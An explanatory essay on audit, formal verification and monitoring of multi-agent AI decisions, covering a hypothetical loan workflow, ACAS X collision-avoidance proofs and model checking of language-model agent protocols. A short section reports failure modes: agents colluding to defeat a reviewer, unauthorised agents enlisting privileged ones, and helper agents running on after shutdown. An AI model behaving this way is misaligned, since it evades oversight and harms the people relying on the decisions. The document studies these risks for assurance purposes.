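# Audit, formal verification and monitoring as grounds for trust in multi-agent AI decisions

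## Multi-agent decisions and three ways of checking them

A multi-agent AI decision is one that several AI programs produce together, each doing part of the work. People who rely on such a decision, or regulate it, can check it through audit, formal verification and monitoring. All three methods are older than today's AI. Accountants audit company books, engineers prove properties of railway signalling software, and stock exchanges monitor trading for signs of trouble.

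Take a loan application at a hypothetical lender. An identity agent compares the applicant's passport with a government register and marks her identity as confirmed. An income agent reads her payslips and bank statements and writes down a monthly income. An approving agent takes both results, adds a credit score, and grants or refuses the loan. No employee looks at the file. Lenders already use AI heavily in some places: credit granting is the leading use of AI in Latin America, at 10% of adoption in the region, according to customer data from the software company Databricks in Computer Weekly's *Uso de sistemas multiagente creció 327%, revela Databricks*. (That figure covers AI of every sort, not only teams of agents.)

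Suppose the lender refuses the applicant, and she asks why she should accept the result. The decision depended on how the agents' three outputs combined, so it isn't enough for the lender to show that each agent did well in testing. She also needs evidence about the agents as a group.

### Agents and operators

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions toward a goal with limited human direction. Much of the recent literature deals with agents built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes such an agent as a loop in which the program plans a step, acts with its tools, observes the result and repeats. The lender's income agent qualifies if it can detect a missing payslip and request it,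 but not if it only copies one number from one form. Reid and colleagues point out that self-driving cars and rule-based automation run the same kind of loop without a language model, so a trading program counts as an agent too.

A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose actions together determine an outcome, whether or not they communicate. For example, if two petrol stations' pricing programs each respond to the other's posted price, they together determine what drivers pay, even if they never exchange a message. Several running copies of one program also count as several agents, because each works from its own context.

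An operator is the organization that runs an agent and is responsible for it. At the lender, one operator runs the whole team, so it can read every message between the agents, rewrite their instructions and switch them all off. Agents run by different operators can affect one another just as strongly, but each operator sees only its own logs and can correct only its own agents. Reid and colleagues divide this second case into agents whose operators have agreed on common rules, as on a trading platform, and agents that meet on the open internet with no one in charge.

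An operator can misjudge which situation it is in. For example, if the applicant has her own AI assistant fill in the form, the lender's system includes an agent the lender does not control, and testing only the lender's three agents no longer covers everything that shapes the decision.

Companies in 2026 have many AI agents but seem to have few teams of agents. *The state of AI in 2026* by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) reports that in the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion reported scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. These figures don't measure the use of multi-agent systems. In a Deloitte survey of 501 executives, about 15% reported large-scale, coordinated use of several agents, according to the Russian business site Инк. Databricks found that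 multi-agent workflows among its customers grew by 327% in four months, but it sells tools for building them, and only 19% of the organisations had put agents of any kind into production. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, marketplaces, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and concluded that deliberate coordination between agents was rare. The main exception was programming tools in which one agent hands sub-tasks to others. Surveys like these cover companies' own agents, so they miss rival companies' programs that react to one another in a market.

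### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the stance of relying on a system, and trustworthiness is the property of the system that warrants this reliance. People may trust an untrustworthy system or refuse to trust a trustworthy one.

VentureBeat's surveys of companies with autonomous agents show how fast trust in agents can change. In July 2026, 75% of respondents either let agents make certain changes to live software based on automated tests alone or were preparing to within a year. In August the share was 56%, as Plumb reported in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026). The 19-point fall reflects a change in managers' attitudes, and perhaps in which managers answered, but the agents may have been just as reliable in August as in July.

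Evidence lets an outsider tell whether a system is trustworthy, but does not make it so. Some definitions nevertheless make evidence part of trustworthiness. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) defines trustworthiness as a "validated and verified claim" of responsible use, a phrase taken from an international standard. By that definition, a sound system that nobody has checked is not yet trustworthy. The applicant would do better to distinguish trustworthiness from evidence of it, because she could then complain separately that the lender's system is bad and that the lender cannot show her it is good.

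A claim that an agent can be relied on must also state the task and the time. *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B* (Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah, 2023) uses the example of an autonomous delivery vehicle. Even if the vehicle has a spotless record, nobody should count on it for today's delivery if its battery is low. Nor does being trusted with five kilograms of groceries mean it can be trusted with passengers. In the paper's strict sense, agent *i* trusts agent *j* for task *t* only if *i* can verify that *j* is both able and committed to do *t*. Similarly, it may be reasonable to rely on the loan agents for salaried applicants but not for self-employed ones.

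### What the lender has to state and record

Nobody can check a system without a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The lender's might contain these two rules:

- The approving agent never grants a loan unless identity and income are both confirmed.
- Among applicants with equal repayment prospects, approval rates for men and women differ by at most two percentage points.

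An examiner can check the rule about confirmation by reading the trace of one application. A trace is the ordered record of events in one run of the system, for example: passport matched, payslips read, income entered, score fetched, loan granted. Checking the rule about approval rates takes thousands of traces, because no single trace could show a breach.

A local check tests one agent's behaviour. For example, the lender might test whether the income agent's figure falls within 5% of what a human clerk would enter. An approval rate is a group-level outcome, a result the agents produce together, like a market price or a crash. Passing every local check does not guarantee a fair group-level outcome, and a mathematical proof shows this for credit decisions.

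### Audit, formal verification and monitoring

Four questions separate the methods: what the checker examines, when, who does the checking, and what kind of conclusion follows.

| | What | When | Who | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Audit** | A system, its records or its operator, against stated criteria | At a point in time, often after the event | Someone other than those who run the system | A finding about the period and records covered |
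| **Formal verification** | A model of the system, against a specification | Usually before use, and again after a change of design | Usually designers or researchers, with proof software | Every run of the model meets the specification, if the assumptions hold |
| **Monitoring** | The system in use | Continuously | The operator, a platform or a supervisor, mostly through software | An alarm or intervention, or none, under a set rule |

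An auditor of the lender works from records, which limit what the auditor can find. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, divide a defensible finding into five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with the rule, who was responsible, and how well the record is protected against tampering. They allow three results for compliance: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell.

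The situation described by the third result arises easily. Suppose the lender's rule requires an income check to be less than 30 days old at approval, but the log has no field for the date of the check. The auditor then cannot tell whether any given loan complied, however many events the log contains. Nian and colleagues prove this in general form and fairly call it "not a deep result", but it means that whoever designs the log determines which rules an auditor can ever apply. Handoffs between agents cause a similar problem. If the log shows the approving agent's decision but not which agent supplied the income figure, the auditor can see who acted last but cannot trace an error in the figure to its source.

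The lender keeps its own logs, so it could also tamper with them. Attestation guards against this by providing cryptographic or hardware evidence that the stated system produced a record and that nobody has altered it since. One common method uses a chain of hashes, short codes each computed from an entry and the previous code, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. Adding a digital signature lets an outsider verify the record without relying on the lender's system. In Nian and colleagues' tests, checking each action before it ran and keeping tamper-evident records added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds. Cryptography does not help establish whether an auditor paid by the lender is independent enough.

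Formal verification is a mathematical proof, or an exhaustive machine check, that a model of a system meets a specification under stated assumptions. Take the rule that no loan is approved unless identity and income are confirmed, and call it *I*. The verifier describes everything the agents can do as a list of events, each with a guard, meaning a condition that must be true before the event can happen. The guard on "approve" is that both confirmations are present. Then the verifier proves two things. *I* is true at the start, when there are no approvals. And for every event, if *I* and the guard *G* are true in the state *v* before it, *I* is still true in the state *v′* after it:

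*I*(*v*) ∧ *G*(*v*) ⇒ *I*(*v′*)

*I* is therefore true in every state the model can reach, however many steps it takes. Attempting the proof can also reveal design flaws that ordinary testing might miss. For example, if the identity agent can withdraw a confirmation after the loan has gone through, the proof fails at that event.

Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah use this method on a small model of customers and delivery vehicles. They prove, among other things, that each customer always has at least one set of vehicles to trust with each task. When they leave out the guards, the proof fails. Their model assumes that agents know one another's abilities perfectly, and it reduces a vehicle's commitment to a yes or a no. If a vehicle announced a commitment and then ignored it, the proof would still hold, but the customer's groceries would not arrive. The lender's proof has the same weakness,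 because rule *I* still holds if the income agent confirms a forged payslip.

Monitoring is continuous observation of a system in use, with a rule for when to raise an alarm or intervene. The lender might have software that alerts a manager whenever the daily approval rate moves more than five percentage points from its monthly average. An advertising campaign that attracted unusually strong applicants would trigger a false alarm, meaning a warning about behaviour that broke no rule. Widening the band to ten points would reduce false alarms but miss more real faults. Monitoring is also limited by how much people can review. Reid and colleagues describe reviewers who face more agent activity than they can read and end up approving whatever they are sent.

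Lupo and colleagues argue that periodic audits cannot keep up with agents that change quickly and may exist only briefly, and that assurance should become continuous, as it already is in much of cybersecurity. The argument about speed is plausible, but the evidence for their own framework is weaker, since they evaluated it on a benchmark they built themselves and demonstrated it on one deployment of Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

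### How groups of agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the usual starting point. It sorts failures by the agents' objectives and by whether the agents are meant to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to act together. At the lender, the income agent might enter pay before tax while the approving agent reads the figure as take-home pay. Hammond and colleagues tested a clearer case with two language models acting as drivers. They trained one on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and the other on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Each driver followed a correct rule, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. The same models without this training failed in 2. The experimenters created the conflict deliberately, so the result doesn't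 estimate how often such failures would happen on real roads.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly to mean cases where agents' interests partly overlap and they reach one outcome when another would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Overfishing is the classic example. They cite an experiment in which Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models manage a shared fishery, a common pasture and a pollution limit. Even the best models prevented the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

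Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, usually at someone else's expense. The standard example is sellers who jointly keep prices high, and pricing programs may learn to do this without instructions from their operators. Collusion can also defeat a safeguard. If the lender adds a fourth agent to review approvals, the review is useful only if the reviewer does not collude with the agent it reviews.

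Hammond and colleagues deal separately with failures caused by incompetence or weak security, which are the subject of much of the newer work. Reid and colleagues describe cascading errors, in which one agent accepts another's mistake as input, and false consensus. They cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, so a second income agent would be a weaker check than the lender might hope. The newer work also describes failures of authority, in which an agent without permission gets a more privileged agent to act for it, or helper agents keep running after someone has shut down the agent that started them.

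*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) goes further in claiming that collusion, cascading failures and information leaks between agents "cannot be predicted" from tests of single agents. This is nearly true by definition for collusion, which requires more than one agent, but it is too strong for cascading failures. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak in which a chain of three agents in turn planned, carried out and criticised a task. A flawed plan from the first agent was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. A lender worried about cascading failures would therefore learn a good deal from testing its identity agent alone.

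## Proving aircraft collision avoidance safe

Aircraft collision avoidance is a popular subject for formal verification because the specification, that aircraft must not collide, is clear. It is also a multi-agent decision, because when two airliners fly towards each other, how far apart they pass depends on what both crews do, and each crew takes advice from its own on-board computer.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started developing the first such computer, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), in the 1970s after a series of mid-air collisions. TCAS later became mandatory on large passenger aircraft. Its intended successor, ACAS X, is a complete redesign, and researchers worked on verifying it while the FAA was still developing it.

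### How ACAS X picks an advisory

ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft and, when one becomes a threat, gives the pilot a spoken and visual instruction called an advisory. Advisories concern only vertical speed. "Climb 1,500" means climb at 1,500 feet per minute or faster, and "Do not climb" means fly level or descend. There are 16 of these, plus "Clear of conflict", which means the pilot doesn't need to do anything. The pilot moves the controls, but ACAS X counts as an agent because it chooses the manoeuvre.

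The aim is to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The other aircraft (the "intruder") must therefore never enter a puck-shaped region around the pilot's own aircraft (the "ownship").

ACAS X chooses advisories using scores calculated in advance. Engineers wrote a probabilistic model of how two aircraft might climb, descend or turn, and set a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for issuing an advisory, since pilots may start to ignore a system that interrupts them too often. An optimization program then calculated the expected score of every advisory in every situation on a grid. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the scores at the surrounding grid points and, after some adjustments, issues the advisory that scores best. Because advisories carry a penalty, this method sometimes allows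 slightly more risk in order to interrupt pilots less often.

A good table can't guarantee that the aircraft will avoid each other, because the intruder's crew is making decisions at the same time. Both aircraft may move into the same path, like two people in a corridor who step to the same side. If both carry a collision avoidance system, the two computers can coordinate their advisories, but the crews may still react late or follow some other instruction.

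### Safe regions

Verifying the table directly is infeasible. Its 29,212,664 interpolation regions give rise to at least half a trillion cases, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021). Infinitely many flight paths could follow from each case.

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) worked out a "safe region" for each advisory, the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid a near collision. They proved the regions correct without using the table, and a program could then compare the table with the regions. When the FAA changes the table, researchers have to repeat the comparison but not the proof.

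Their model is a hybrid system, meaning one that combines discrete steps (a new advisory) with continuous motion (flight). Take two aircraft flying head-on. Let *r* be the horizontal distance between them, *s* their closing speed, *h* the intruder's height above the ownship, *v* the ownship's climb rate relative to the intruder, and *a* the ownship's vertical acceleration. The equations of motion are:

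*r′* = −*s*, *h′* = −*v*, *v′* = *a*

The condition for no near collision, in feet, is:

|*r*| > 500 or |*h*| > 100

Suppose ACAS X advises a climb at rate *u*. A pilot complies by climbing at *u* or faster, or by accelerating upwards at *b* or more until reaching that rate. The model sets *b* at a quarter of gravity, following the ACAS X design. There are infinitely many ways to comply, but only the lowest path matters, because every other one lies above it. Along this lowest path, the height gained after time *t* is:

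*N*(*t*) = *vt* + ½*bt*² until the aircraft reaches the advised rate, at *t* = (*u* − *v*)/*b*

*N*(*t*) = *ut* − (*u* − *v*)²/2*b* from then on

The intruder is in the safe region if, for every future time *t*:

|*r* − *st*| > 500 or *h* − *N*(*t*) < −100

Whenever the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, even the lowest compliant path is more than 100 feet above the intruder.

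The safe region is also the invariant, the condition that stays true throughout, like the lender's rule that no loan goes through without both confirmations. Setting *t* = 0 in the formula shows that an aircraft inside the region is not in a near collision now. As time passes, a complying pilot keeps the aircraft on or above the lowest path, so the condition remains true. In the model, ACAS X may change its advisory only if the current situation lies in the new advisory's safe region. So if the encounter began in a safe region, no sequence of advisories can lead to a near collision. Jeannin and colleagues checked this argument with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems.

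The formula is slow to evaluate because it covers every future time, and there are hundreds of billions of situations to compare. The team therefore derived a set of plain inequalities and proved them equivalent to the formula. They also extended the model to include pilots' reaction times. ACAS X's designers assume pilots take up to five seconds to respond to a first advisory and up to three to respond to a stronger follow-up.

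### One encounter in numbers

Two aircraft fly level and head-on, 20,500 feet apart, closing at 1,000 feet per second (about 590 knots). The intruder is 80 feet lower. If neither aircraft maneuvers, they will have a near collision between 20 and 21 seconds later, when they are within 500 feet horizontally and 80 feet apart vertically.

ACAS X issues "Climb 1,500", an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The pilot stays level for five seconds and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. Reaching the advised rate takes 3.1 seconds and gains 39 feet. The remaining 11.9 seconds of steady climb add 297 feet. After 20 seconds the ownship is 336 feet higher than it started and 416 feet above the intruder, and the gap is still growing, so the advisory is safe.

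Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results:

| Assumption | Vertical gap at 20 seconds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot reacts after 5 seconds, intruder stays level | 416 feet | Safe |
| Pilot reacts after 15 seconds, intruder stays level | 166 feet | Safe |
| Pilot reacts after 5 seconds, intruder starts an identical climb at the same moment | 80 feet | Near collision |

A pilot who responds very slowly still avoids a collision, but the climb gives no benefit if the intruder makes the same climb. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed.

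The example makes the favourable assumption that the pilot flies level while reacting. Jeannin and colleagues allow for a pilot who is manoeuvring the wrong way at the time, with acceleration typically limited to half of gravity. Five seconds at that limit, followed by a minimal response, would leave the ownship more than 500 feet below its starting height at the 20th second. Under this stricter assumption, "Climb 1,500" would no longer count as safe.

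### Letting the other aircraft choose

In 2021, Cleaveland and colleagues removed the assumption of a passive intruder by replacing the hybrid system with a hybrid game, in which two players make independent choices. The proof has to show that one player has a winning strategy, a way to succeed whatever the other does. Treating the intruder as an opponent covers every mistake its crew could make within the stated limits, even though its pilot isn't trying to crash.

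In the version with vertical manoeuvres, the intruder may accelerate up or down by as much as *c* and may change its acceleration at any time. The ownship must choose its own acceleration without knowing the intruder's, because ACAS X tracks the positions and velocities of other aircraft but not their acceleration. The winning strategy for a climb is to accelerate at *b* + *c* until the ownship is climbing relative to the intruder at the target rate, and at *c* after that. Whatever the intruder does, the ownship's upward acceleration relative to it is at least *b* until it reaches that rate. The earlier safe region therefore still works, since its formula uses only relative height and relative speed.

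Suppose the intruder in the encounter above climbs at 1,500 feet per minute. If the ownship accelerates twice as hard and climbs at 3,000 feet per minute, the gap at the 20th second is again 416 feet.

This result holds only if the ownship is physically capable of the acceleration *b* + *c*. Cleaveland and colleagues state that no strategy can guarantee escape from an intruder that is strictly more manoeuvrable. In a separate model, the intruder can change the closing speed, for example by turning, but cannot turn round and chase the ownship.

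The two proofs also guarantee different things. The hybrid-system proof covers every way of complying with an advisory, while the game proof shows only that at least one good response exists. A pilot who does no more than "Climb 1,500" requires would still be 80 feet from the climbing intruder. The phrase "formally verified" does not convey this difference, which matters considerably to someone deciding whether to rely on the system.

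### What the comparison found

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) reported the comparison for run 13, a version of the table, in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They checked all 648,591,384,375 grid points, each a combination of positions, speeds and the advisory already in force. With a three-second pilot delay, about 15.2 billion points (2.3%) were counterexamples, meaning that the table's choice lay outside its safe region even though some other advisory would have been safe.

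The other 97.7% includes situations in which no advisory could help, such as two aircraft already too close to manoeuvre, so the table was not necessarily safe there.

In one counterexample, the aircraft using the system was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder that was 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. They were 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing slowly, at 180 feet per second. If both had carried on, they would have crossed in height before they met horizontally, and passed about 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table's advisory was "Do not climb". A pilot who obeyed would have levelled off in the intruder's path and come within 67 feet of it vertically about 20 seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues traced the fault largely to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began improving them.

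In other counterexamples, the table gave no advisory when one was needed. In one, the intruder was almost directly overhead, 1,000 feet up and descending fast, and the table returned "Clear of conflict". If the ownship's pilot climbed during the next second, even the strongest available descent advisory would then come too late. Issuing that advisory immediately would have prevented the near collision.

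The system's designers called many of the counterexamples false alarms. ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later, but the 2015 comparison required every advisory to be safe if followed forever. In response, the 2016 paper introduced a weaker standard, under which an advisory is "safeable" if it is already safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. The counterexamples led to changes in the design, and the engineers' objections also led to a change in the specification. An outsider who reads that a system meets its specification therefore needs to know which version it meets.

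The comparison also left out parts of ACAS X. It tested only grid points, but real encounters fall between them, where interpolation can select an advisory that is not the best choice at any corner of the grid cell. It assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. Most seriously for a multi-agent system, it covered only the table, whose scores ACAS X adjusts in flight to account for the ground and to coordinate with other equipped aircraft. The proof and the comparison therefore provide no direct evidence about the mechanism meant to stop two ACAS X computers from choosing incompatible manoeuvres.

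### The work behind the proofs

*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin, 2022) reports that the original proof required on the order of hundreds of hours of human interaction with the theorem prover. The paper's method automates one laborious part, turning the "for every future time" formula into plain inequalities. Seen from the side, the moving puck is a rectangle, and the edge of a safe region mostly follows the path of one of its corners, so a program can trace the corners. The program produced the general ACAS X inequalities in 0.57 seconds.

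That comparison slightly overstates the new method's advantage, because a standard algebra algorithm did the same ACAS X calculation in 1.1 seconds. The advantage was much clearer for a turning drone, where the corner method took 45 seconds and the standard algorithm had not finished after eight hours. Kheterpal and colleagues leave it to future work to generate a proof that a theorem prover could check.

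Allowing the intruder to manoeuvre and the advisory to change makes the proofs much longer. The simplest model in the 2021 study took 163 proof steps, which the computer checked in 18 seconds. The most general model took 2,782 steps, which the computer checked in 23 minutes, and people had to find the winning strategies themselves.

Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, present a technique for updating a safety proof when the design changes. It transfers the old proof to the new version and requires new argument only for the part that changed. They tried it on the replacement of the slow ACAS X formula by the fast inequalities, a step that had taken more than 200 commands to prove manually and took 16 with their technique. The technique doesn't strengthen the guarantee, but it makes keeping a proof up to date more realistic as engineers revise the system.

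### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system, and both units worked, advising the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. But an air traffic controller, who had noticed the conflict late and could not see the TCAS advisories, had told the Tupolev's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

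Cleaveland and colleagues describe the accident as a failure of TCAS. Jeannin and colleagues attribute it to conflicting advice from TCAS and air traffic control, which is the better description because the two TCAS advisories were compatible. The German investigators also faulted the international rules for not stating clearly enough which instruction a crew should follow. The rules now give priority to the collision avoidance system.

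According to Cleaveland and colleagues, an earlier verification of TCAS by Lygeros and Lynch assumed that two equipped aircraft would end up with opposite advisories. The aircraft at Überlingen did. The ACAS X safe regions of 2015 and 2016 would not have covered the encounter, because they assume an intruder that doesn't change its vertical speed. The hybrid game comes closer if the Boeing is treated as the ownship, because it allows for intruder manoeuvres like the Tupolev's descent. A winning response may therefore have existed for the Boeing, if its crew could have found it. None of the theorems applies with the Tupolev as the ownship, because they all assume that the ownship's pilot acts on the advisory. The models also leave out the air traffic controller.

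A proof covers only the agents and messages in its model, and somebody has to decide which ones to include. Adding an air traffic controller to the model would help with another accident like the one at Überlingen, but not with an influence that nobody has thought of.

### Certification, flight tests and operational monitoring

Aviation authorities require more than a proof to approve equipment. They check it against published requirements, many of which are hard to express mathematically. In *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System*, Brat, Bushnell and colleagues (2015) tried to do this for the simulated flight controls of a mid-size airliner. One federal regulation, for example, requires that pilots be able to counteract certain failures "without requiring exceptional pilot skill or strength". The team started with 88 requirements that were more specific and used pilot training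 manuals to help derive 20 properties. Even some of these were ambiguous or contradicted one another.

Most of the 20 also rested on assumptions about physics. For example, the team could prove that the control system sends a pitch-up command when the aircraft is climbing too slowly, but not that the aircraft would then climb faster. Aerospace experts confirmed such assumptions without formal proof. The simulator's original developers had also compared its behaviour with that of an experimental aircraft in flight tests, which provides evidence about how the aircraft responds to commands.

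Flight tests of a collision avoidance system put real sensors, radio links and pilots into staged encounters. Engineers can measure errors in position estimates and crews' reaction times, then check whether the values used in the model were reasonable. They can stage only a limited number of encounters, so they also run large simulations, many based on recorded flights. Cleaveland and colleagues cite a stress-testing study in which Lee and colleagues searched for and found encounters where TCAS avoids a near collision and ACAS X does not. Simulation can include noise and odd behaviour that a proof leaves out, but it cannot show that no bad case remains.

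Monitoring ordinary flights can reveal problems that nobody thought to model or test. The TCAS advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" asked pilots to reduce their rate of climb or descent. Monitoring showed that some crews misunderstood it and manoeuvred in the wrong direction, although the geometry of the advisory was fine. A later version of TCAS replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off".

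Proofs can also contribute to monitoring. In 2015 Jeannin and colleagues proposed a small extra component that would check each final advisory against the safe regions in flight and replace it if necessary. Because it would check the final advisory, it would also cover situations between grid points, where advisories are interpolated. It would not catch two aircraft's computers both advising a climb, because each advisory could pass a check that assumes the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed. In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues build a controller that picks only from manoeuvres with a safety proof. Both designs depend on assumptions about sensors and aircraft motion, which also have to be monitored.

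### Neural networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its tables take up 2 gigabytes, too much for some older flight computers, so researchers have trained neural networks to imitate them. *Safety of NN Controlled Systems* (Claviere, 2020) reports that the neural version takes up 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the original, and has nearly the same running time.

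The network only approximates the table, so evidence about the table doesn't apply to the network. The network also has no grid points to check one by one, so a verifier has to show that it behaves well over whole continuous ranges of inputs. Existing tools can prove, for instance, that a network never returns "Clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and straight ahead. But such a property concerns a single decision, and whether the aircraft collide depends on a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next.

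In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the full loop of network and aircraft for an early prototype of the ACAS Xu networks. They made the task as easy as they reasonably could by assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance and an intruder that flies straight, but still found encounters that ended in a collision. These collisions rule out a proof of safety for those networks, since less favourable assumptions would not remove them.

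A more constructive approach is to prove that a region is safe, then prove that the network's advisories always stay within it. In 2021, Cleaveland and colleagues saw a serious obstacle to this approach, because safe regions have curved boundaries (accelerating aircraft follow parabolas) and the network tools of the time could handle only straight-edged regions. In 2024, Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer got around this by dividing a curved problem into many straight-edged ones and using exact reasoning where the approximation was too coarse. They applied the method to networks that give climb and descend advisories. They proved safety over unlimited time for two scenarios, and mapped all the regions containing counterexamples for unsafe scenarios.

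The method therefore extends to learned controllers, at least to ones like these. The networks are small, they take a few numbers as input and choose from a short list of advisories, and the rest of the model comes from the physics of flight. Agents built on language models have none of these advantages, and researchers who want to prove properties of a group of them usually model the protocol the agents follow rather than the agents themselves.

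## Checking language-model agents that share a workflow

Suppose a company uses two language-model agents to handle supplier invoices. An approving agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and approves or rejects it. A paying agent looks up the approval and sends the money. The approving agent can also withdraw an approval, for example if the supplier reports that it sent the wrong invoice. The company wants a guarantee that no invoice will be paid without a valid approval.

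The company can write a protocol that sets out the steps the two agents are supposed to take and the orders in which those steps can happen. It can check this protocol before the agents run, and then check what the agents actually do.

### The rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, such as G ("at every step"), F ("now or at some later step") and O ("now or at some earlier step"). A first attempt at the company's rule, for an invoice *i*, is:

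G ( pay(*i*) → O approve(*i*) )

In words, the paying agent never pays an invoice unless the approving agent has approved it at some point. This is too weak. If the approving agent approves on Monday and withdraws the approval on Tuesday, a payment on Wednesday still satisfies the formula. The operator S, for "since", fixes the problem:

G ( pay(*i*) → ( ¬withdraw(*i*) S approve(*i*) ) )

The part after the arrow is true if the approving agent has approved the invoice and has not since withdrawn the approval. It becomes true again if the agent approves the invoice again after a withdrawal.

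### Trying every order of events

Model checking is a form of formal verification in which a program visits every state that a model of a system can reach and tests whether a rule holds. The program either confirms the rule for the whole model or prints a counterexample, a list of steps that breaks the rule.

A model of the invoice workflow can be very small. The approval is missing, valid or withdrawn. The paying agent is waiting, has checked the approval, or has paid. Four events are possible:

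- **Approve**, if there is no approval yet.
- **Withdraw**, if the approval is valid.
- **Check**, if the approval is valid and the paying agent is waiting.
- **Pay**, if the paying agent has checked.

There are nine combinations of the two agents' states, and the workflow can reach seven of them. (The paying agent can't have checked or paid on an approval that never existed.) A model checker would search these seven almost instantly and find this sequence:

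1. The approving agent approves the invoice.
2. The paying agent checks the approval and finds it valid.
3. The approving agent withdraws the approval.
4. The paying agent pays.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which program acts first. If only half a second passes between the check and the payment, the company might process invoices for years before a withdrawal falls in the gap, so testing would probably miss the problem. The model contains no durations, so the checker tries a withdrawal at every point where one is possible.

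If an agent pays an invoice after the approving agent has withdrawn its approval, the invoice ends up paid and the approval withdrawn. The final state is the same in a harmless run where the agent pays before the withdrawal. The model checker therefore has to test whether the approval is valid at the moment of payment. An auditor with only the final records couldn't tell the two runs apart.

One repair is a lock that only one agent can hold at a time. The paying agent takes the invoice's lock before checking the approval and releases it after paying, and the approving agent needs the same lock to withdraw the approval. The approving agent can therefore withdraw it only before the check, which prevents the payment, or after the payment, when the company has to ask for its money back.

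Locks can also cause deadlock. Suppose both agents also need a lock on the company's ledger. If the paying agent holds the invoice and waits for the ledger while the approving agent holds the ledger and waits for the invoice, neither can ever continue. This doesn't break the payment rule, since nobody pays anything, so the company has to specify separately that deadlock must not occur.

### How the number of states grows

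Ten agents with ten states each have 10¹⁰ possible combinations of states. A program that checked a million per second would need almost three hours, and an eleventh agent would raise this to more than a day. Unread messages increase the number further, because the same combination can occur with different messages waiting. This growth, known as state explosion, is the main limit on model checking.

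The growth is usually less extreme in practice because a system reaches only some of its combinations. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a classic puzzle in which philosophers sit round a table and each needs both neighbouring forks to eat. The model had 336 reachable states with three philosophers, about 17,000 with five and 867,000 with seven, so each extra philosopher multiplied the number by about seven. Engineers also limit the model, for example by allowing at most three unread messages between any two agents, but the result then holds only within that limit.

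### Repairing a protocol with counterexamples

TraceFix uses a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write the protocol and a model checker to find its faults. The language model reads a task description and lists the agents, the locks and the messages each agent may send. It then writes each agent's steps in a form that software translates into TLA+, a language for describing systems in which many things happen at once. The model checker searches for violations, and the language model uses each counterexample to edit the steps until the checker finds no more. Finally, the software copies the steps into the instructions of the agents that will do the work.

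Xia and colleagues tried this on 48 tasks of their own design, with three to seven agents each, in settings such as software development and drug discovery. The first draft passed the checker in 30 tasks, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Only 4 of the 16 hardest tasks passed at the first attempt, but all nine tasks that used only locks did. The failures came from messages combined with retries and multi-step exchanges. Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks.

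In one task, seven agents write a survey paper. Four researchers request figures from a data analyst, and in the first draft of the workflow the analyst stops work after answering each researcher once. The checker found a 97-step sequence in which the reviewer sends a section back to its researcher for revision. The researcher asks the analyst for new figures and waits forever, the reviewer waits for the researcher, and the editor waits for the reviewer. In the repaired version, the analyst keeps working until every researcher reports being finished. After a second, similar repair, the checker searched 7.7 million states and found no violation.

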